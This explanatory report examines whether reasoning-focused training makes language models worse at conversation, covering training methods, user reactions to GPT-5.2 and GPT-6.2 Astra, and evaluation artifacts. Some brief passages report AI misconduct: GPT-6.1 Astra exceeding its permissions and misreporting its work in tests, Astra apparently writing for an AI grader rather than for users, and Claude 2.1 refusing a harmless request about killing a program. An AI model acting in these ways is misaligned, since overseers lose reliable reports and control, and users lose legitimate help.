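# Does training language models for reasoning make them worse at conversation and social tasks?

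## How reasoning models are trained and what conversational competence means

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The first successful ones were OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Other developers soon followed. The training relies on mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a computer can check, and it has made language models far better at such problems. Some users and researchers think it has also made them worse at dealing with people, and complain of stiff prose, ignored instructions and a poor sense of what someone wants. Others blame neglect in other parts of the training, or misleading tests. Much of the disagreement depends on what each step of the training rewards.

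### From text prediction to reasoning

Training starts with text prediction. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later training steps, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and eventually plant breeders' rights. A model that has been through the later steps answers in two sentences.

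Those later steps make up post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Some open recipes now use around a million. Imitation teaches the model what a good reply looks like, but each example contains only one answer and doesn't show why another would be worse.

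Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds the missing comparison between answers. It uses comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, most people can tell which of two poems is better but few can write a masterpiece. In the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A second model, the reward model, then learned to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. When the scores are equal, the odds are even. When they differ by two, a person should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. In many recent recipes, another language model ranks the answers instead of people.

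Once the reward model exists, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the full reward is:

score(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The second term penalizes drifting from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because a reward model only approximates human judgment. If the model is optimized too heavily for the reward model's score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

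Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training recipe, which pays a fixed amount for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. With the amount set to one:

score(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y is correct, and 0 if it is not

For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number and compares it with a stored solution. For code, it runs tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its model, describes a typical loop. The model writes 16 answers to one question, and the algorithm scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 are right and only correctness counts, each right answer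 scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is why many developers keep only the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. DeepSeek's program also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but not for explaining well. During this training, the model's answers grew longer and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

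Many reasoning models were never trained with this loop. They were trained by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning of a student model on answers written by another, usually stronger, teacher model. Distillation is cheaper than reinforcement learning, and the student may learn the teacher's manner as well as its mathematics. In a newer variant, which Lambert finds in a number of training recipes from 2026, the student writes its own answers and learns from several specialist teachers.

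Commercial models usually combine several of these steps, as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 do. Verma (2026) writes in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste by having a learned judge evaluate answers, and RLVR teaches judgment by having a program check them.

### One letter under two rewards

Suppose a woman writes that her father died on Sunday. She wants help with a letter to his old colleagues, under 200 words and not religious.

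Under RLHF, a labeler might compare two replies. One expresses sympathy, asks what her father was like to work with and offers a short draft. The other is a template with blanks for the name and date. Most people would probably choose the first, and a reward model trained on many such choices will tend to score it higher. The score covers the whole reply, so tone, length, tact and the order of its parts can all affect it.

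This training still misses a lot. The labeler is a stranger guessing what the woman wants, and Ouyang et al. acknowledge that labelers and users may differ. Their InstructGPT labelers also filled in twelve items about each answer, including overall quality, obedience to the instruction, made-up facts and harmful advice. None covered warmth, which could count only through the labeler's general impression. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted labelers' choices about 72% of the time, or 70% for labelers whose choices weren't used in training. Lambert's lecture also notes that reward models tend to favor long answers and answers that tell people what they want to hear. A gushing letter could therefore score higher than a plain one that the colleagues would have preferred.

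No stored solution exists for RLVR to compare the letter with, so most recipes would leave the prompt out of this part of the training. A developer can still reward the requirements that a program can check, such as length, and *Tulu 3* did include instructions of this kind. But a word counter would give 1 to a curt notice of 150 words and 0 to a beautiful letter of 205. Even "not religious" is hard to check, because a list of forbidden words would catch "God" but might miss a line about Dad looking down on us.

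Lambert's textbook makes the same point with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One tells the user to "stop overthinking it", and the other begins "That sounds really stressful". Both then recommend practice and rest, so a program that checked the advice would give them equal marks, though a panicking person would surely notice the difference.

A correctness reward therefore doesn't depend on warmth. If warmth falls during RLVR, the cause has to be indirect, such as a cold tone that happens to accompany correct answers or a gradual drift that the reward doesn't correct.

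### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. It is also what the penalty in the RLHF formula comes to, averaged over the answers that the model now writes:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), summed over all possible answers y

In a made-up case with only two possible openings, the starting model begins half its replies to bereaved users with condolences and half with a question. After training, it begins 90% with condolences and 10% with a question. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence isn't a true distance, though people in the field often call it one.

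Divergence between the original and the retrained model seems to be a good warning sign of lost skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it accounted for nearly all the variation in how much the model forgot (R² = 0.96), even though they measured it on prompts from the new task rather than the old ones. But divergence doesn't show whether a model has improved or worsened. It can increase whether the model becomes kinder or colder to bereaved people, so a large divergence is a reason to test the old skills, not a substitute for testing them.

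Many reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty altogether because a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a reward model, and because developers want the model to explore. For R1, DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty (β = 0.001) and reset the reference model to the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could keep moving away from where it started. In theory, this leaves conversational habits less protected than they were under RLHF, but it takes experiments to show whether they actually get worse.

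### The parts of conversational competence

Being good at conversation takes several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Writing the letter involves most of them. Following instructions means staying under 200 words and leaving religion out. Inferring what others think means noticing that some of the colleagues may not yet know he is dead, so the letter has to break the news before it offers comfort. If the woman's brother wants a different letter, cooperating means helping them agree on a text they can both sign. Playing a role means writing in a daughter's voice throughout, without slipping back into an assistant's.

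Readable prose is the most visible part. It means sentences that a tired person can understand in one reading, and no bullet points in a letter of mourning. Managing a dialogue means that the model asks one useful question before drafting, still remembers the answer four messages later, and recognizes when she has what she came for. Warmth means acknowledging the loss in proportion while still telling her unwelcome things, for example that the draft she likes gets a date wrong. Cultural fit depends on where the colleagues live, since what consoles readers in Leeds may seem cold or presumptuous in Lagos.

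Some of these eight come much closer to having right answers than others. A program can count words, and a researcher can write a question about who knows what and store the correct answer, but tact has no such answer. So there is no reason to expect reasoning training to affect all eight in the same way, and a study that finds better reasoning about other people's beliefs does not show how the training affects prose.

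### Regression, shortfall and artifact

When a reasoning model does badly on one of these skills, at least three different things may have happened.

A regression is a decline in a skill after training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a base model with 14 billion parameters to imitate a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on one mathematics competition rose from 13 to 52, but its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits, fell from 69.2 to 42.3.

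Developers earlier worried about the reverse, that training on human feedback would make models worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and called this drop an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

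A shortfall is a skill that improves, but less than it would have under other training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small base model with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts, varying only the source of the prompts and the reward. They then measured how often a language-model judge preferred each copy's replies to open-ended requests over a fixed rival's. The base model won 4.3% of the time, compared with 29.9% after RLVR on mathematics and 61.2% after training on chat prompts with a reward model. People who compare the mathematics-trained copy only with the base model will conclude that mathematics training helps conversation, while those who compare it only with the chat-trained copy may conclude that it hurts. Both conclusions rest on a correct reading of the data, and a good deal of the public argument seems to be of this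 kind.

An artifact is a measured difference caused by the test or the comparison rather than by the skill being tested. Lambert notes that changing how a question is formatted can lower the same model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Language models used as judges also have biases, which can create or hide a difference.

### Four comparisons, from strongest to weakest

The most informative comparison is between the same model before and after a single training stage. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both do this, and because everything else stays fixed, they can attribute the change to the training. However, their models are small and their training runs short, so the experiments don't closely resemble how commercial models are made. The results also depend on the starting model. A base model can barely hold a conversation, so almost any post-training will make it look better at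 conversation. Part of the rise from 4.3% to 29.9% may only reflect the model learning to give an answer and stop.

The next comparison is between the same model with thinking turned on and off, which Qwen3, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron and several others allow. Because the weights are identical, any difference comes from what the model does before it answers, and no other comparison isolates that effect more cleanly. But it reveals little about the effects of training. If RLVR has damaged the model's prose, the damage may be present in both settings, and the comparison would then show no difference.

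Sibling models share a base model but differ in their post-training. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-known pair, and Lambert prints a short poem about a goldfish by each. V3 immediately writes two tidy rhyming stanzas. R1 first writes a lengthy plan, including a note to avoid clichés, and then produces fourteen denser and stranger lines. Readers will differ on which poem is better, and they can't tell whether the reinforcement learning, the example answers in the fine-tuning or the planning caused the difference, because the models differ in all three.

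Successive product releases are the weakest evidence, but they are what most users have to rely on. Between versions, a company may change the base model, the training data, the hidden instructions before every chat and the filters around the model, and the leading developers don't publish full details. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a program on a server. He thinks RLHF alone does not explain the refusal, and points to the settings in which the company ran the model, such as its hidden instructions. A user who finds this year's model colder than last year's may be right but unable to tell which change caused it.

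## Three views of whether reasoning training does harm

People who find a reasoning model colder or harder to follow than an older one explain it in three ways. Some think the loss is inherent in rewarding correct answers. Others think it is real but avoidable, and that it happens when developers neglect conversation or use a damaging training method. A third group thinks most reported losses are artifacts of how models are tested and compared, and some of them add that reasoning improves social skills. Each view could be right about a different skill. Reasoning training might make a model's prose permanently less readable, weaken its instruction following only when the method is poor, and improve its ability to work out what each person knows.

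### The case that the loss is inherent

This argument starts from the drift that RLVR leaves uncorrected. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and four are correct. Seven of the 16 are in a clipped style full of jargon, including three of the correct ones. Under the scoring DeepSeek used for R1, the clipped answers average about +0.41 and the nine plainer ones about −0.32. Training then makes the clipped style more likely, although nobody asked for it and the program did not score style.

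The example only shows that such a drift can happen, since the plain answers might be the correct ones in another batch. People who think the loss is inherent give reasons to expect the drift to go in the bad direction. During training, only the model has to read its chain of thought, so nothing discourages private shorthand, and some suspect that this habit carries over into answers, making them too dense for a reader to absorb comfortably. A long chain also puts thousands of tokens between the user's instruction and the final answer, which may be why strong reasoners do badly on MathIF, a test of whether models obey instructions while solving mathematics problems. Some requests, such as the bereaved daughter's, don't call for analysis at all, and researchers who study role-play have a similar worry about characters whose lines come from deliberation.

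On this view, the habits that annoy users also make the model good at mathematics, so a developer can't remove them without making the model somewhat worse at mathematics. This means that no training method, starting from the same base model and using the same amount of training, could produce equally good reasoning and better conversation. That is a much stronger claim than saying that a particular model got better at reasoning and worse at conversation. The obvious objection is that developers rarely reward correctness alone.

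### The case that the loss is avoidable

A developer can pay the model for both things at once:

score(x, y) = c(x, y) + λ · r(x, y)

Here c is the reward for a correct answer, r is the reward model's score, and λ sets how much that score counts. If two answers are equally correct, the one people would rather read gets the higher total reward. The two goals conflict only where the clearer answer is less often right, and there is no obvious reason to expect this often. People who hold this view would attribute users' complaints to training recipes in which λ was close to zero or few prompts resembled conversation.

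They also have a precedent in InstructGPT's alignment tax, most of which OpenAI's researchers undid. The training method may matter as much as the goal. Huan and colleagues' model became much worse at following instructions after imitating another model's solutions, and teaching it the same mathematics differently might have done less damage.

This view is hard to refute because its defenders can respond to any failed training recipe by saying that a better one exists. It becomes a serious claim only when someone names a remedy that works without lowering reasoning scores. If a company has to take computing power and staff away from reasoning to fix conversation, the loss in conversational ability is avoidable in principle, but the company may keep choosing to accept it.

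### The case that most losses are artifacts

Every complaint that reasoning training makes models worse at conversation rests on a comparison, and most of the comparisons are poor. A user used to one model's style may mistake any change for a decline. An LLM judge biased toward long answers may score a model lower for being brief. Even in a well-controlled experiment, such as the one by Yin and colleagues, the model used for comparison can determine whether mathematics training seems to help or hurt.

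A stronger form of this view is that reasoning helps. A model that reasons before writing the letter can allow for old colleagues who haven't heard about the death. It can also count the words in its draft and check whether the request as worded is quite what the user needs.

That's a good argument about letters that need planning, but it explains less well why people who use many models every day keep describing similar faults, or why the company that made one of those models agreed with them.

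### OpenAI's admission about GPT-5.2

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known statement in this dispute at a town hall for developers in January 2026. Asked about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided, "for good reason", to put most of its effort into making GPT-5.2 good at reasoning, coding and engineering. The company had "limited bandwidth", he said, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, and thought even models built for coding should "write well, too".

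OpenAI's marketing is consistent with this account. As Search Engine Journal points out, the company introduced GPT-4.5 as a model that "feels more natural" to talk to and helps people improve their writing. It promoted GPT-5.2 for spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and mentioned writing only briefly, saying that the Instant version, meant for quick answers, was better at technical writing.

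Altman's explanation closely matches the view that the loss is avoidable. He blamed a decision about where to put effort, and didn't say that training for reasoning damages prose. But he could honestly have given the same answer if the training had done the damage and OpenAI had neglected to repair it. He also had a commercial reason to describe the fault as one that the next version would fix.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2 is a poor way to find out what changed the prose, because any of several differences between the models could have changed it. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and it didn't write a chain of thought before answering. GPT-5.2 was trained differently, and people could use it with or without extended thinking.

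In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins quotes a review of GPT-5.2 by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who noticed a "flatter tone", worse translation and a marked decline in the instant mode. If Gupta is right about the instant mode, a long chain of thought before each answer can't fully explain the decline, because that mode is meant to answer without one. But this is one blogger's impression, and Gupta's other complaints, such as forgotten details and misread cross-references in long documents, have little to do with conversational manner.

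OpenAI later worked on conversation separately. In June 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make it "more fun to talk to", as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*. The company listed a more conversational manner, better handling of several requirements at once and a better grasp of the goal behind a question. These are close to what users had missed, and OpenAI evidently thought it could improve them without waiting for a new model. The announcement can't show whether the update made the model worse at mathematics.

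### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. The release page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has headings for professional documents, computer use, web design, code and cybersecurity, but none for writing or conversation. In a post announcing the models, reprinted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman wrote that they were very smart but that OpenAI had more work to do to make them "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases.

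Many early users agreed that more work was needed. GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, collected their opinions in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), whose title contrasts soaring benchmark scores with failures in use. Eight minutes after GPT-6.2 launched, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable, odd and harder to steer.

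The most detailed complaint came from Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following, whose post had more than a million views. Browne praised Astra's code reviews and credited it with a server design that saved him $25,000 a month, but he found it miserable to work with. Asked to build a level for a video game, it ran for two hours and then stopped to ask him about an internal temporary file with an unintelligible name. It wrote in its own jargon even though his standing instructions asked for the simplest possible words. When he asked why part of his setup had become slow, it wrote four paragraphs about how a package manager stores files. He gave the same question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered in one sentence that his solid-state drive was too slow.

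Dan Shipper, the founder of the media company Every, also disliked the prose, which he said an obsession with brevity had made obscure. GeekPark reports that in OpenAI's safety documentation, the score on a mental-health benchmark fell from 58.7% for the previous version to 53.3%, because the model answered too quickly instead of asking about the person's circumstances. This drop is the most direct evidence about social skill in the episode, but both models reason, so comparing them can't show what reasoning training did.

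The Chinese outlet ifanr was kinder to the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026) called the bad reviews a little unfair and described elaborate 3D scenes that early users had made at low cost. In one test, Astra built a scene of a fishing boat among glaciers in 41 minutes for $8.20, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took nearly two hours and cost $81.10. ifanr's longer review, *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), praised the model's games and web design but found its writing and communication weak.

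Mowshowitz judges that most people disliked Astra. He describes it as high in intelligence and low in wisdom, very good at extremely hard problems but very bad at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user meant. But he also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a workplace benchmark, about four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission before acting. Browne's two-hour wait may have come from the same habit, which is maddening when the question is about a temporary file, though welcome when a stranger's medical records are involved.

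### Why the testimony doesn't settle the matter

People who think the loss is inherent can point out that OpenAI has twice in one year released a model that was stronger at technical work and then conceded that it was worse to read or work with. They can argue that if effort were enough to make the models better at conversation, OpenAI would have done it in the ten months after the town hall.

But the months in between don't fit a steady decline. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Every's reviewers wrote in *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* that it had given them writing they "wanted to keep". GPT-6 Astra was a far stronger reasoner than GPT-5.2, so if stronger reasoning always meant worse prose, they should have liked its writing less than earlier models'. Their founder complained about GPT-6.2 roughly two months later, so something in that short period probably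 matters more than the general direction of training since 2024.

Obscure answers have several possible causes. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI advertised better results with fewer output tokens, and that its developer guide describes Astra as more concise by default. The guide also suggests that developers reconsider old instructions to "be concise". If a user had added such an instruction to shorten a wordier model's answers, it would now shorten answers that are already brief, and the user might well find them obscure. That part of the problem would come from the prompt.

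Safety work may have contributed too. GeekPark reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at the last moment, after it exceeded its permissions and misreported its work in tests, and moved about a quarter of its product engineers to help the safety team. This shift of staff resembles the "limited bandwidth" of January and is unrelated to whether training on mathematics makes a model's prose worse.

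Comparisons between rival models also count against the inherent view. Shipper preferred Fable 5.2, which also scored higher than Astra on a general capability index, 65 against 62. Opus 5.5, which gave Browne his one-sentence answer, scored 59. So models of roughly equal ability can differ a lot in how well they communicate. This isn't conclusive, because the companies start from different base models and Fable 5.2 cost over six times as much per task. Fable 5.2 might also have been even more pleasant with less reasoning training.

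The reviewers were also not typical chat users. OpenAI first released GPT-6.2 through its work and coding tools and its developer interface, but not for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most of the loudest complaints therefore came from people supervising long technical jobs, whose conversations with the model differ from those of someone who is grieving. A week after the launch, OpenAI released a version of Sol for everyday chat, as Europa Press reported in *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026). OpenAI presumably believes that more work on the model's conversation will improve it. It may also believe that one version can't serve technical work and everyday chat equally well, which would give the inherent view some support.

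This evidence fits the view that the loss is avoidable at least as well as the view that it is inherent, and probably somewhat better. Only OpenAI could isolate the cause, because that would require training a second GPT-6.2 with the same base model, length settings and safety measures but without the reasoning training, and letting people use both without knowing which was which.

### What each view predicts

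Smaller experiments can test the views, because the views lead to different expectations.

| | Thinking switched off | Comparisons matched | Conversational training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent loss | Conversation is still worse than before reasoning training | The reasoning-trained copy is worse under every recipe, and the gap grows with more training | Conversation recovers only as reasoning gets worse |
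| Avoidable loss | Conversation may or may not recover | The reasoning-trained copy is worse under some recipes only | Conversation recovers and reasoning holds up |
| Artifact or benefit | Conversation stays the same or gets worse | The gap disappears, or the reasoning-trained copy is better | There is little lost ground to recover |

Switching thinking off is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. If the model's conversation recovers completely, the chain of thought caused the harm, and a developer could have the model answer ordinary messages without one, so the loss would hardly count as inherent. If conversation stays poor, the training may have changed the model itself, or the developer may never have trained it to converse well in either mode. Outside developers can't run this test on GPT-6.2 because, according to GeekPark, OpenAI doesn't let them turn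 reasoning off.

A matched comparison has to include the model's score from before the training. Without it, readers can mistake a lower conversation score than the comparison model's for a decline from the model's own earlier score. A lower score is to be expected when a developer spends the whole training budget on mathematics.

The clearest way to test the inherent view against the avoidable one is to add conversational training and measure both skills. Controlled studies of rewards do this on a small scale. Suppose one copy of a model scores 80 on mathematics and 40 on conversation after reasoning training, and another scores 50 and 70 after conversational training. If a third copy gets both kinds of training and scores 79 and 69, the loss was avoidable. If it scores 65 and 55, the loss may be inherent, but before concluding that, the experimenters would have to try other mixtures and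 check that the third copy hadn't received only half as much of each kind of training.

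## How measurement can create or hide a decline

In a hypothetical comparison, a chat model satisfies 70 of 100 requests, a reasoning model of the same size satisfies 50, and a researcher reports that reasoning training lowered the score by 20 points. Several common mistakes could produce that gap without any loss of skill.

### Mismatched starting models

The reasoning model and the chat model it is compared with may have been built on different base models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the starting models for 21 reasoning models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and built the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions on Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics. A researcher who compares the 7-billion-parameter version with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat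 model, is comparing a mathematics specialist with a model trained to converse.

Suppose the mathematics base in the invented case satisfied 35 requests before distillation. Distillation then raised the score by 15 points, so the reported 20-point loss is what remains of a 35-point gap that existed before the training.

The same list shows why comparisons across sizes can mislead. DeepSeek built the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students on the general Qwen2.5, so if the larger students converse better, their size may not be the only reason. Two other reasoning models, s1.1-7B and OpenThinker-7B, are much better suited to a before-and-after comparison because their developers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. The starting score also matters for summary measures such as Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index, which compares a model's change on other tasks with its change on mathematics.

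### Answers that the scoring program can't read

In a test of social understanding, the scoring program has to find the model's answer in its reply. If the program looks for "Answer: B" and the model ends with "so she must still think it's in the drawer", the model gets no credit, even if that answer is correct. If 15 of the reasoning model's 50 failures in the invented case are correct answers that the program missed in this way, the model's true score is 65.

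Reasoning models seem especially prone to this. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that they often depart from the requested format, so it used a language model instead of fixed patterns to find the answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that failure rates for fixed patterns on a multiple-choice science test ranged from zero for several models to 97.6% for one with 1.7 billion parameters. That model's score would be almost useless as a measure of its knowledge of science.

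Manik and Wang (2026) report in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* that Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning did very badly on their mathematics tests, mostly because its replies lacked a final answer that the scoring program could extract. They warn against treating the scores as a measure of its mathematical ability. They also tested four models on science questions with two prompts. Average accuracy was 57.9% with a prompt that asked for reasoning but allowed only the answer in the reply, and 89.3% with one that allowed a few short steps followed by a marked final line. When a different program scored the same replies to the first prompt, accuracy was 72.9%, 15 points higher.

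Researchers also have to decide how to score replies they can't read. With 60 right answers, 20 wrong and 20 unreadable, a model scores 60% if unreadable replies count as wrong and 75% if they are left out. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out. This made little difference, because a hand check of 500 replies found only 1.3% unreadable. But about a fifth of those repeated a character endlessly, which a user would count as a failure.

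A model that does not use the requested format has failed to follow an instruction, even if it interpreted the question correctly. An unreadable reply can therefore be a real fault in a test of instruction following, even though it can be an artifact in a test of social understanding.

### Reasoning cut off by a token limit

Researchers usually cap the number of tokens a model can generate, to save money. A chat model may need 150 tokens to write a letter, while a reasoning model may use 2,000 on reasoning before it starts the letter. With a cap of 512, the chat model finishes, but the reasoning model is cut off about a quarter of the way through its reasoning. If an LLM judge is shown that partial reasoning, it will reasonably give it a low score, even though the cap stopped the model before it could write the letter.

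Such caps can affect nearly every reply. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), one reasoning model with a 512-token thinking limit reached that limit in 62% to 99.7% of test calls, depending on the test. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports few unreadable replies overall. One exception was an RLVR-trained model answering hard mathematics problems with limits of 128 to 512 tokens. Even a larger cap can leave the cause of a decline uncertain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) allowed 8,192 tokens and says the cap may account for part of the decline it measured on the longest problems. The study did not record how often each model reached the cap.

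A separate error in Manik and Wang's work shows that a faulty test can also inflate a reasoning model's score. In their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct answer was in position A for all 500 questions, and Phi-4-Reasoning looked exceptionally strong. After they shuffled the options, it scored 10% or less, below the 23.8% it would have earned by always choosing A. But the corrected test allowed only 256 tokens per reply, so the low score may understate the model's ability.

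### Prompts and settings that suit one model

Language models pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable tokens, and two others, top-k and top-p, exclude the least probable ones. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. Many researchers use zero for every model because it makes results easier to repeat, but developers often recommend a different temperature for reasoning. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), the recommended temperature for Qwen3's thinking mode is 0.6.

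Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and found that changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, while changing top-p changed them by up to 8. Running one model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Even with everything else fixed, scores varied widely between runs on tests of 30 or 40 questions, where one more correct answer adds about three points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs and using the best settings for each model.

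Testing ordinary and reasoning models with identical settings is not necessarily fair. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used temperature zero and up to 4,096 tokens for ordinary models, but a temperature of 0.6 and up to 32,768 tokens for DeepSeek-R1. It also checked the replies to make sure none were cut off.

Chance also limits what a small test can establish. If two models score 70 and 50 on a test of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A gap of 20 points is unlikely to come from the choice of requests alone, but a gap of 10 easily could.

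### LLM judges and long answers

Researchers often compare two pieces of writing, such as letters of condolence, by asking a language model which is better. AlpacaEval, a well-known test of this kind, has 805 fairly simple requests. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed the baseline model's prompt and compared the new answers with its usual ones. The new answers won 22.9% of the time when the prompt asked the model to be concise, and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Some of the extra detail was probably useful, but adding one sentence to a prompt shouldn't change a model's score this much.

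Newer LLM judges may be less biased, but the evidence on length bias conflicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias toward long answers in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, but almost no bias toward an answer's position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used a single rubric and warns against generalizing. The choice of judge may explain some of the disagreement. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude leaned toward the shorter version and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Whether a terse reasoning model wins a comparison could therefore depend on the judge.

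The usual correction is a regression. Dubois and colleagues estimate the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on request *x*:

P(m preferred) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The first term is the difference in the models' general strength. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how much length sways the judge. The tanh function limits the effect of large differences, since 3,000 extra words won't sway a judge ten times as much as 300. The third term accounts for requests that are harder for one model than for the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the requests.

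The numbers in this example are invented. A reasoning model is slightly stronger than the baseline, with θₘ − θ_b = 0.2, but its answer is one standard deviation shorter. If φ is 1 and the third term is 0, the length term is tanh(−1), or about −0.76. The sum is then −0.56 and the model wins 36% of the time, which makes it look weaker than the baseline. Removing the length term corrects for this and raises its win rate to 55%. Length can also hide a real weakness. A model with a strength difference of −0.3 and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 61% of the time before the correction and 43% after it.

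The length correction narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

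People like long answers too, so Chatbot Arena also needed a correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression behind their ranking. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the others. With these adjustments, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth.

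Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, also uses style control, with an LLM judge. A model could raise its score by giving more detail, but this advantage disappeared when style was controlled for.

### When style is part of the skill

One objection to controlling for style is that style is much of what people mean by good conversation. If reasoning training makes a model curt and a regression then removes the effect of curtness, the adjusted scores won't show the decline, even though users still experience it.

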